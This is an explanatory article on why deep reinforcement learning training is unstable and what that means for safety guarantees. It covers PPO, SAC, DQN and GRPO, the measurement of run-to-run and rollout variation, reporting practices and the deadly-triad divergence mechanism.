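# Instability in deep reinforcement learning and why it makes safety guarantees harder

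## How a deep reinforcement learning agent is trained, and what a safety guarantee claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, identify two features that distinguish the method. The learner has to find good actions by trying them, and the reward for an action may come long after it. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, instead of the lookup table used in simpler systems. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games, control robots, and train language models on mathematics problems.

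Deep reinforcement learning has a reputation for instability. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) identified its brittleness and the amount of data it needs as two obstacles to real-world use. Two training runs with identical settings can produce agents of very different quality. An agent can lose skills during training, and a finished agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Whether this instability makes safety harder to guarantee than it is for ordinary software depends on how training works and what a guarantee claims.

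### One round of training

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a common test problem and small enough to follow step by step. It is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, with a motor at each of its six hinges. The task is to walk to the right. The part that selects the motor commands is called the agent, and everything the commands act on is called the environment.

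At each step the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, and nine velocities. The state is the complete description of the situation, and an observation may omit parts of it. Here the observation by default omits how far the robot has travelled. Much of the literature uses "state" for both.

The agent responds with an action, in this case six torques, each between −1 and 1. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained an earlier version of this walker. Their policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 5,700 adjustable numbers, or parameters. For each torque, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the actual torque at random from that curve.

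The random draw makes the agent explore on some of its steps, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. If it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it would never find a better one. The agent also has to exploit what it has already learned, and Sutton and Barto call balancing the two a dilemma that remains unresolved after decades of mathematical study.

The simulator then moves time forward by 0.008 seconds and returns a new observation together with a reward, which for the walker is

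$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + \dots + a_6^2)$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a_1$ to $a_6$ are the torques. The 1 is a bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen, and the last term is a small charge for effort. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt from start to finish. It ends when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, when the torso tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

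The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Schulman and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Liu's course notes, *0. RL Basics*, give the rule of thumb that training takes into account rewards up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, called the effective horizon. For the walker, that is about 100 steps, or 0.8 seconds.

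Rewards arrive one step at a time, while a stumble may have its cause half a second earlier. To assign credit, most algorithms estimate a value function: the return to expect from a given state if the policy carries on from there. Schulman and colleagues trained a second network for this. Suppose it predicts 250 before a step and 251 after it, and the step's reward is 2.5. Reward plus discounted prediction comes to 2.5 + 0.99 × 251, or about 251, which is one point more than the network predicted beforehand. The action therefore seems to have gone slightly better than the policy's average, and that difference is a one-step estimate of its advantage. (The calculation leans on the network's own guess about the future, a practice known as bootstrapping, which has much to do with why training goes wrong.)

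After 2,048 steps, about 16 seconds of simulated time, the program stops collecting data and updates the policy network. It makes torques with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It goes through the batch ten times in groups of 64 steps, making one small adjustment per group, or 320 in total. Then it discards the batch and collects another 2,048 steps with the updated policy. A training run of a million steps contains just under 490 such rounds and a little over two hours of simulated time.

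How far a single round should move the policy is a delicate matter. Schulman and colleagues limited it by changing the objective that the update maximises. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ the estimated advantage. The objective is the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

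where the clip function holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as probable as before, making it more probable still adds nothing to the objective. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, the limit applies only to improvements, and a change for the worse counts in full. The clip removes the incentive for a large move without forbidding one. Its effect was large all the same. Schulman and colleagues tried the objective with and without the clip on seven simulated robots, three runs each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The unclipped version averaged −0.39, because on one of the robots training left the policy far worse than a random one.

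### Why the data set moves

Supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, has no such loop. A developer collects examples with correct answers, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in each, and the network learns to reproduce the answers. The photographs and labels stay the same whether the network improves or gets worse during training.

The walker's training data come from its own attempts to walk. Early on, a policy that topples after 60 steps fills its batch of 2,048 with about 34 short falls, and the batch contains nothing about a tenth stride because the walker never gets that far. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave the example of a game in which the network currently estimates that moving left is best. Most of the next training data then come from the left of the screen, and if the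 estimates change to favour moving right, most of the data come from the right. They pointed out that this can produce feedback loops in which the parameters settle on poor values or diverge.

The learning targets also change during training because they depend on the value network's own current parameters, whereas a photograph's label is fixed before training begins. The reward indicates how well or badly a step went, but not what the right action was or which of the six torques was responsible for the result.

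### Four algorithms

Schulman and colleagues' proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an on-policy method, meaning that each update uses data the current policy has just collected. According to Liu's notes, fresh data is needed because changing the policy changes both its actions and the states it will reach, so old data may describe states the new policy no longer visits. Off-policy methods reuse old data or learn about one policy from the behaviour of another. This greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed, but Haarnoja and colleagues observed that combining off-policy learning with neural networks makes stability harder to achieve.

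DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, is off-policy. The network uses the last four frames of a video game to estimate the return from each available joystick action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It explores by taking random actions, always at first and 10% of the time after the first million frames. It trains on random samples from a memory of the most recent million frames. DQN suits games with 4 to 18 possible actions, but it cannot be applied directly to the walker, whose torques can take any value in a range.

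Soft actor-critic (SAC) is Haarnoja and colleagues' off-policy method for problems with continuous actions, like the walker's. It trains a policy network alongside value networks and adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy's actions random, so the training objective itself encourages exploration.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, adapts PPO to language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, trained a model to solve mathematics problems. Here the state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. A value network for such a model would be about as large as the model itself, so GRPO omits it. Instead, the program samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the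 group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The score is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that scoring, if 16 of the 64 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *SPS* (2026), a paper on exploration in language-model training, lists GRPO among the most widely adopted algorithms for such training.

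### Training and use

At some point the developer stops updating the network's parameters and puts the network to work as a frozen policy. The rule for choosing actions is now fixed, but the walker's behaviour can still vary. It starts each episode from a slightly different random pose, and if the program still draws torques from the bell curves, the same observation can produce different actions.

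Some systems keep learning while in use. Sutton and Barto give the example of a controller that adjusts a petroleum refinery in real time, trading off yield, cost and quality. Its policy may change after engineers examine it, so any claim about the controller has to cover the policies it may later learn as well as its current one.

An agent that learns on the real system must also explore on it. A simulated walker can fall ten thousand times without harm, but a controller learning at a working refinery tries unfamiliar settings on real petroleum. Safety during training and safety in use are therefore separate claims, and a developer who trains in simulation and deploys a frozen policy may need only the claim about use.

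### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a justified claim that a stated system, under stated conditions, avoids a stated harm, either always or with at least a stated probability. "The robot is safe" is not a guarantee because it leaves out the conditions, the harm and how reliably the robot avoids it.

A conventional program shows how the parts of a safety guarantee fit together. In a lift, a short program called the door interlock lets the motor run only while the door contacts read "closed". The system is one version of that program on one type of controller. The operating conditions are that the controller has power within its rated range and runs at its rated temperature. The harm is a command to the motor while a contact reads "open", and the claim is that this never happens. If the system also includes the contacts, the harm becomes a car that moves with its door open.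 The engineer can't claim that this never happens, because switches wear out and sometimes stick, and has to give a probability instead, such as a maximum rate of failure per hour of operation.

A safety guarantee for the walker can take the same form. The system is one frozen set of parameters, along with the rule for drawing torques. The conditions are the simulator's: a flat floor, a particular friction at the feet, a starting pose within 0.005 of the standard one in every coordinate, and 1,000 steps. The harm is a fall, which can be defined by the simulator's rule for ending an episode, so the walker falls when its torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres or its torso tilts past one radian. The claim might be that at least 999 episodes in 1,000 pass without a fall.

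A safety guarantee for a walking agent must be stated in terms of falls, because an agent that falls can still earn a high return. A walker that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, while one that runs at three metres per second and falls after 500 steps earns about 2,000. Training that raises the return will therefore favour the runner, which would also rank first in a table of average returns even though it falls every time.

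Such a claim can rest on testing, proof, or a controlled development process, and makers of conventional safety equipment often combine them. Testing means running the system under the stated conditions and recording whether the harm occurs. If the interlock has five on-off inputs and no memory, a tester can try all 32 cases; for the walker, testing means running many episodes and counting falls. Proof means deriving the claim by logic or mathematics. For the interlock, the engineer shows from the program's text that no path leads to the motor command while a contact reads "open". For the walker, the engineer shows from the network's parameters and the simulator's equations that no permitted starting pose leads to a fall. A controlled development process provides evidence from how people made the system: they wrote the requirements first, a second engineer reviewed the code, someone logged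 every change, and anyone can rebuild the same program from the same source. For the walker, this evidence concerns the training procedure rather than the finished policy, so the developer has to show that the procedure, followed as written, reliably produces policies that keep the walker from falling.

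## Three kinds of variation and how each is measured

Suppose a developer trains the two-legged walker ten times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. This produces ten learning curves, each a plot of return against training steps, and ten frozen policies that the developer can run repeatedly. Returns will vary along each curve, between runs, and between episodes of the same frozen policy.

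Within-run instability is variation along one curve, meaning swings or losses of performance during a single training run. The walker's return might climb to 3,000, fall to 800 over a few rounds of updates, and climb again. A large fall counts as a collapse if the run never recovers, or recovers only slowly. Within-run instability matters most for a system that keeps learning while in use, like the refinery controller, because every dip happens on the real equipment. It also makes more work for developers who train in simulation. As Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, when training is unstable, developers have to save and test the policy more often to catch it at its peak.

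Run-to-run variation is the spread of results across training runs with the same algorithm, settings, code and environment. It matters for claims about a training procedure. If three in ten runs produce a walker that cannot stand, following the procedure exactly is weak evidence that the next walker will stand.

Rollout variability is the spread of results when one frozen policy is run repeatedly. It matters directly for claims such as "at least 999 episodes in 1,000 pass without a fall". *Let's Play Again*, a 2019 study of Atari agents, describes itself as the first to examine the variability of individual trained agents, although researchers already knew that the seed could decide whether training worked at all.

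A developer can have one of these problems without the others. Ten training runs might produce seven walkers that never fall and three that always fall, so each policy is consistent across episodes but the results vary between runs. Or all ten walkers might fall once in every twenty episodes, in which case the runs would look identical in a table of averages even though every policy would be unsafe.

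### Ten runs with a mean of 612

Most published results summarize several runs, and the choice of summary determines whether a reader can see the variation among them. For example, on a task scored from 0 to 1,000 points per episode, ten training runs might have final scores of 900, 890, 880, 870, 860, 850, 840, 20, 10 and 0. Seven runs learned the task and three learned almost nothing.

The mean is 612, and no run scored within 200 points of it. The procedure produces good agents and useless ones, but someone who read only the mean would expect mediocre ones. The median is 855, which describes the seven good runs well but would be the same if the three failures had scored 500 each.

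The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 416. Researchers often draw it as a band around the mean, which here would run from 196 to 1,028. That band extends past the task's maximum possible score but excludes all three failed runs.

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 416/√10, or about 131. It estimates how far the mean of these ten runs is likely to lie from the mean of an unlimited number of runs. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would shrink to about 12 and the developer would know the mean quite precisely, but three runs in ten would still fail.

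Two other measures describe the spread itself. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which covers the middle half of the results. For the ten runs it is about 650 points (the exact figure depends on how one interpolates between runs). But it leaves out the tails. If the run that scored 20 had scored 830 instead, only two runs would have failed and the interquartile range would be about 45. The procedure would then look very dependable, even though one run in five still fails.

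Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad tail. It comes from finance, and Chan and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the score below which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lie. In words, it is the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst 30% of the ten runs it is (20 + 10 + 0)/3 = 10. For the worst half it is 344, so a CVaR means little unless the author also gives the fraction.

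### Uncertainty, settings and non-determinism

The standard error, like a confidence interval, describes uncertainty about an average. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. These statistics are useful for judging whether algorithm A is better than algorithm B on average, so they should shrink with more data. They don't measure how bad the next run might be. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) argue in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reporting them as measures of variation is a misuse that can hide a wide spread. The ten runs support this argument, since none of them falls within one standard error of the mean, a range of 481 to 743.

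A separate kind of variation comes from hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training starts, such as the size of the network or of each update. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with five runs per setting. A policy network with two layers of 64 units averaged a return of 2,201, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units averaged −1,180. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same change lowered the average from 2,790 to 61. Results also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. Three implementations of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that explicitly limits how far each update may move the policy, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same small network.

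These are differences between configurations, which a developer can deal with, at least in principle, by finding a good configuration and writing it down. Run-to-run variation is the difference in results that remains when the configuration is fixed. The two get mixed up in practice because a developer who tries twenty settings with one run each can't tell a good setting from a lucky seed.

Non-determinism, in the strict sense, means that a program can give different results from the same inputs and the same seed. It is one source of run-to-run variation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn that fixing the seed may not control it, because graphics processors and machine-learning software can add randomness. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined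 sources of randomness individually, whereas earlier work had measured the combined effect of changing seeds.

Removing non-determinism would not remove run-to-run variation. On a perfectly deterministic machine, seed 7 gives the same walker every time, but seed 8 may still give one that can't stand. Determinism lets the developer reproduce a particular result, which helps with debugging, but it doesn't show how typical that result is. The standard in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that others can trace the experiment, the researchers have measured the variance, and the conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed. It does not require two runs to match bit for bit. The book's sample code includes an option for deterministic operations, with a comment that the option can slow training and may not cover every operation.

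### Measures for each kind

Chan and colleagues at Google wanted a standard set of measurements for all three kinds of variation. For each kind, they measured the width of the distribution with the interquartile range and the severity of its bad tail with CVaR.

| Kind of variation | Width | Bad tail |
|---|---|---|
| Within-run instability | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, inside a sliding window | CVaR of the changes between evaluations; CVaR of drawdown |
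| Run-to-run variation | Interquartile range across runs at the same point in training, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Rollout variability | Interquartile range across rollouts of one frozen policy | CVaR across rollouts of one frozen policy |

Within-run instability needs the most care to measure, because scores are supposed to change during a good training run. A run whose evaluations go 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 has a wide range of scores but no instability. Chan and colleagues therefore measure the interquartile range of the differences between consecutive evaluations. In this run every difference is 200, so the interquartile range is zero. A run that goes 0, 500, 100, 700, 800 ends at the same score, but its differences are 500, −400, 600 and 100, so the interquartile range is large.

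CVaR of the differences gives the average size of the worst sudden drops. It would miss a slow decline. If a walker reaches 800 and then loses 20 points at each of the next 20 evaluations, no single drop is alarming, yet half of its performance has gone. Drawdown, another measure borrowed from finance, covers this case:

$$\text{Drawdown}_T = R_T - \max_{t \le T} R_t$$

Here $R_T$ is the performance at time $T$, and the maximum is the run's best performance so far. At the end of the slide, the drawdown is −400. The CVaR of the drawdowns measures how far below its earlier peak a run is, on average, at its worst points, whether it fell all at once or in twenty small steps.

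Chan and colleagues took differences instead of subtracting a fitted trend line because they regard training curves as an accumulation of shocks, in which a setback shifts the rest of the run and nothing pulls it back to a fixed path. Their evidence for this view is mixed. A standard statistical test rejected the pure accumulation model for 72% of their Atari training runs before differencing and for 92% after it, and they concede that the curves do not fit the model exactly.

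The continuous control experiments used REINFORCE (an early policy-gradient method), PPO, and three related off-policy algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Each algorithm was trained 30 times on each of a set of simulated robots that included the walker, for two million steps per run. An automatic search tuned selected hyperparameters for each task, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation for the results. The last policy from every run was then frozen and run for 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. The Atari experiments used existing training data from DQN and three of its descendants on 60 games, with only five runs per game.

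On the simulated robots, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level. SAC beat TD3 on every measure of reliability during training. After training, when the policies were frozen, both did relatively poorly on every reliability measure. On Atari, Rainbow, an improved DQN, had significantly better median performance than IQN, another DQN descendant, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

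So a developer who picked the algorithm with the best median would have picked one whose trained policies were among the less consistent. Chan and colleagues divided the after-training measures by median performance, so the result isn't just an effect of high scorers having more room to vary. Because tasks have different reward scales, they ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks, which don't show how large the gaps are. "Relatively poorly" therefore means worse than the other algorithms among the five, and SAC's policies could still have been reliable. Rankings also changed somewhat between tasks. SAC's run-to-run spread was the same as or lower than its rivals' on most of the robots, but slightly higher on HalfCheetah.

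### A hundred runs per task

Thirty runs are enough to rank algorithms but not to describe the shape of a distribution in much detail. In June 2026, Tanaka and Mahmood published a larger study. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each, with different seeds, on each of 59 simulated control tasks, 11 from the family that includes the walker and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. They defined a run's performance as its average return over all its training episodes.

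For 100 runs on a task $T$, their main measure is

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M_T - m_T}$$

where $U^{(95)}$ and $U^{(5)}$ are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the runs' performance, and $M_T$ and $m_T$ are the highest and lowest performance possible on the task. In the DeepMind collection the limits are 0 and 1,000 by design. For the other tasks Tanaka and Mahmood used the highest and lowest returns they had observed, which makes those values depend a little on which algorithms they happened to run. An IPR-90 of 20% means that a near-best run and a near-worst run differ by a fifth of the whole scale. For the ten runs with a mean of 612, it is about 89%.

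They chose percentiles because the distributions they found were often far from a bell curve. Some had a long tail of poor runs, and others had two peaks. A normality test rejected a bell curve in about 68% of cases. PPO on pendulum-swingup, a task in which the agent must swing a hanging pendulum upright, is a real counterpart of the ten invented runs. About 30% of the 100 runs failed and finished near zero, outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

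The same problem affects learning curves. Most papers average the runs at each point in training and plot the average as a single line. When some runs succeed and others fail, that line follows a path that no run took. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend drawing every run faintly and highlighting the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. On a task in which a walker only has to stand up, PPO's runs ranged from about 200 to 900 points when plotted this way.

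The comparison also includes TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which learn a model of how the environment responds and use it to plan a few steps ahead. Each ran 100 times on each of the 48 DeepMind tasks, for 500,000 steps per run. The comparison of spread leaves out 27 tasks on which the near-best run of at least one algorithm scored under 200 points, because runs that all fail have similar scores and would look reliable. All percentages in the table are shares of the possible range.

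| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IPR-90 over the whole run (21 tasks) | 29.3% | 19.9% | 12.0% | 18.2% |
| Average IPR-90 over the last 100,000 steps (21 tasks) | 33.4% | 25.3% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| Average median performance (48 tasks) | 28.9% | 26.4% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Average 5th-percentile performance (48 tasks) | 20.6% | 22.2% | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Tasks on which the near-best run scored under 200 (of 48) | 26 | 24 | 17 | 19 |

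The second row matters because performance averaged over a whole run mixes up how fast a run learned with how good it became. Two runs that end with equally good walkers will score differently if one of them learned late. If slow starts explained the spread, it should narrow towards the end of training, but it widened for PPO and SAC and narrowed only slightly for the two planning methods. The choice of 21 tasks does not drive the result either, because the averages were 28%, 19%, 13% and 18% when Tanaka and Mahmood gave each algorithm its own list of tasks, those on which its near-best run passed 200.

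TD-MPC had the least spread and, along with TD-MPC2, the best scores, which suggests that an algorithm can be reliable without performing worse. But on 17 of the 48 tasks, even its near-best run stayed under 200 points.

To judge whether 12% is a lot, Tanaka and Mahmood trained supervised networks 100 times each on three image tasks (recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, and finding objects in photographs). The largest IPR-90 they obtained was 5%. They propose this as a reasonable value, and every algorithm in the table averages above it. The threshold, which they call a heuristic, is rough because it rests on three tasks and because accuracy on a fixed set of images is a different quantity from a robot's return. Still, PPO's IPR-90 is nearly six times the largest supervised value, a difference that is hard to attribute to the choice of threshold.

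Tanaka and Mahmood also tested whether normalising the signals inside the networks would reduce the variation. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to keep them in a moderate range, and a related technique does the same to the output of the last hidden layer. They added either or both to PPO and SAC, and tracked the median as well as the spread, because the spread can also narrow when all the runs become equally bad. For PPO, the changes narrowed the spread with little loss of performance or raised overall performance, most clearly when both were used. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. They kept the default hyperparameters throughout, so SAC might benefit with different settings, but the results show that a remedy that works for one algorithm may not work for another.

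In a final comparison, they returned to Atari and ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five games. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones. Yet its IPR-90 was 14%, against 17% for DQN, so years of improvements had raised the whole distribution but left its width about the same.

IPR-90 ignores the worst 5% of runs, which matters for safety because a procedure in which four runs out of 100 fail outright could still have an IPR-90 close to zero. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that the 90% cut-off has no theoretical basis; they chose it so that one freak run could not distort the result. The measure also needs many runs to be accurate, which they note makes it less suitable for large language models, where a single run is very expensive. It does not directly measure rollout variability, because it uses the returns that agents collect while they are still training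 and exploring.

### What researchers report

Deep reinforcement learning papers have reported averages over a few runs since the field's early years, and Henderson and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of how this can mislead. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some produce larger differences than others, so the p-value should not be read as the probability of this happening by chance.) A researcher who had called one group "our method" and the other "the baseline" could have published an improvement that did not exist.

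According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper. They also found it was not uncommon for researchers to run several trials and report only the best few, which leaves the worst results out of the record.

Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem on a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, per game. Published results on it mostly came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five leading algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied widely from sample to sample. Several published figures were severe over- or underestimates, and one algorithm that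 the literature ranked below another was probably the better of the two. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs. Even at 100 runs, two repetitions of the same experiment could differ by 20%.

Few laboratories have the computing power for that. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on some 50 Atari games, under the standard and much longer protocol, would take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. For studies with 3 to 10 runs, they recommended reporting confidence intervals instead of single numbers and using the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of all results and averages the rest. It gives steadier comparisons than the median and needs far fewer runs.

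The interquartile mean has a drawback for safety questions because it drops the bottom quarter of runs, where the failures are. In the version of the ten-run example with two failures, it is 855, the same as the median. Agarwal and colleagues designed it to compare algorithms, and they also recommended performance profiles, which do include the worst runs. A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceeded it. For the original ten runs, the curve would drop to 70% almost immediately and stay there until a score of 840. Tanaka and Mahmood single out another of Agarwal and colleagues' proposals, the confidence interval around an interquartile mean, as one of the most popular in the field, but they complain that studies reporting it tend to neglect the variation on any single task.

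Practice lags further behind in applied work. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security, on subjects such as intrusion detection, malware and automated network defence. They chose these from 1,603 by requiring either a highly ranked venue or more than ten citations a year, so the sample leans towards influential work. Two reviewers read each paper independently and agreed on 81.5% of their judgements. They settled the rest by discussion and gave the paper the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear.

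Of the 66 papers, 38 (57.6%) did not discuss multiple training runs or variance. Six more (9.1%) did so partially, and 22 (33.3%) trained several policies and analysed the variance. Only 21 papers reported all their hyperparameters, and another 21 reported none. Without them nobody can repeat the runs, and "the same configuration" has no definite meaning. Only 19 papers showed that training had stabilised before it ended, so for most of the others readers cannot tell whether performance had levelled off or was still fluctuating when the final policy was taken.

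McFadden and colleagues showed what a single run can conceal with an experiment of their own. They trained PPO to defend a simulated company network under four different hyperparameter settings, 20 runs each. At 500,000 steps, the upper edge of the confidence interval for one setting would have made it look like the second-best of the four, while its average was lower. They recommend at least five runs, with 20 or 50 for stronger claims, and ask authors to report the interquartile range and CVaR as well as confidence intervals. (How many runs a safety claim needs is a harder question, and the answer depends on how rare the harm has to be.)

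Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), who also co-wrote the review, followed this advice in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained agents to keep an attacker out of a simulated network, with 25 training runs for each setting and 1,000 evaluation episodes for each final policy, and applied the measures of Chan and colleagues. Earlier work on such agents, they write, had reported only the average return and its variance. They compared detailed reward functions, which penalise the agent for every compromised machine and every costly action, with sparse ones, which give a point only when, for instance, the whole network is clean. Within-run instability was about ten times greater with the detailed rewards. One sparse reward, which penalised the agent only when it had lost every machine, also gave very steady training but produced poor agents, so a low instability score does not by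 itself show that an agent performs well.

Bates and colleagues also measured compromises within each time step, because in their simulator an attacker could take over a machine and the defender could restore it before the standard reward was calculated at the end of the step. They counted the largest number of machines compromised at any moment within the step and used that count to calculate the worst-case averages for the frozen policies. With the standard reward alone, an agent could have had a high and steady return while letting the attacker in at every step.

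## Why training diverges, collapses or loses the ability to learn

Three of ten identically configured runs might end with a walker that cannot stand. Researchers have found several mechanisms that can cause such failures, and more than one can act in the same run. The simplest arises because the agent produces its own training data.

### A worse policy gathers worse data

Suppose the walker has learned to stay upright for all 1,000 steps, and then a bad round of updates makes it topple after 60. The previous batch of 2,048 steps held about two full episodes of walking, but the next one holds only short episodes that end in falls.

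Once the robot starts falling early, the policy network trains only on the opening moments of each episode. The same parameters determine its torques in every state, so an update that suits a falling robot also changes the torques it would apply in mid-stride, and the batch has no mid-stride data to correct them. The value network learns to predict the falling policy's low returns. An action that delays the fall from step 60 to step 70 then has a positive advantage, and the next update reinforces it whether or not it leads towards walking.

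An image classifier recovers from a bad update more easily, because the next pass through its labelled photographs corrects it.

The loop amplifies good luck as well as bad, which probably explains some of the failed PPO runs that Tanaka and Mahmood recorded on pendulum-swingup. The agent earns reward on that task only while the pendulum is close to upright. A run that never gets it there collects only zero rewards, so no action looks better than any other, while a run that gets it there a few times by chance can reinforce the actions that worked.

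DQN's memory of past frames weakens the feedback loop between the policy and its training data, because most of each training batch comes from earlier policies and one bad update changes little of it. PPO discards its data after every round, so it lacks this protection. However, training on stored data creates a different problem.

### The deadly triad

Value estimates can grow without limit when training combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, a combination Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Function approximation means estimating values with a formula or network that shares parameters between states, instead of a table with a separate entry for each state.

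van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. It has two states, and from the first the agent always moves to the second. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The learner estimates the value of the first state as $w$ and that of the second as $2w$, where $w$ is the only number it can adjust. Setting $w$ to zero would make both estimates exactly right.

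The standard bootstrapped update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,v(s') - v(s)\,\big]\,\phi(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $v(s) = w\,\phi(s)$, with $\phi$ equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The bracket is the gap between the target and the current estimate. For the first state the reward is 0, the next state's estimate is $2w$ and the current estimate is $w$, which gives

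$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = w\,\big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]$$

The factor in brackets exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 1.098, so 100 updates multiply $w$ by $1.098^{100}$, or about 11,500. An initial error of 0.01 grows to about 115.

If $w$ starts at 1, the target for the first state is 1.98, and the first update raises $w$ to 1.098. The second state's estimate also depends on $w$, so the target rises to 2.17. The gap between the target and the first state's estimate therefore grows from 0.98 to 1.08.

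Updates to the second state would correct the error, but off-policy data supply too few of them. Suppose that each step in the second state ends the episode one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent there. An average update to that state then multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\alpha(1 - 0.9\gamma)$, or about 0.956. An agent that learns from its own current behaviour updates the second state about ten times for each update to the first. Together, these eleven updates multiply $w$ by about 0.70, so the error shrinks. If the program draws the two states equally often from stored data, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by about 1.05, and the error grows.

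Ordinary gradient descent moves downhill on a fixed objective, but bootstrapping generally has no fixed objective because the target changes with the parameters. The simplest bootstrapped method is still guaranteed to converge when the estimates are linear, like $w$ and $2w$, and the data are on-policy. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports a case in which on-policy training diverged too.

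Later versions of DQN add a target network, a copy of the value network that the program uses to compute targets and updates only occasionally. If the program refreshes the copy every 100 updates in the two-state example, the target for the first state stays at 1.98 times the old $w$ between refreshes, and $w$ settles there. So 100 updates roughly double $w$ instead of multiplying it by 11,500. But $w$ roughly doubles again after every refresh, so the target network slows the divergence without stopping it. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) examines whether target networks can do better in theory, but only for linear estimates, which excludes the networks that DQN uses.

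Batches drawn from the replay memory contain steps from a mixture of old policies. This helps against the feedback loop but also makes the updates more off-policy.

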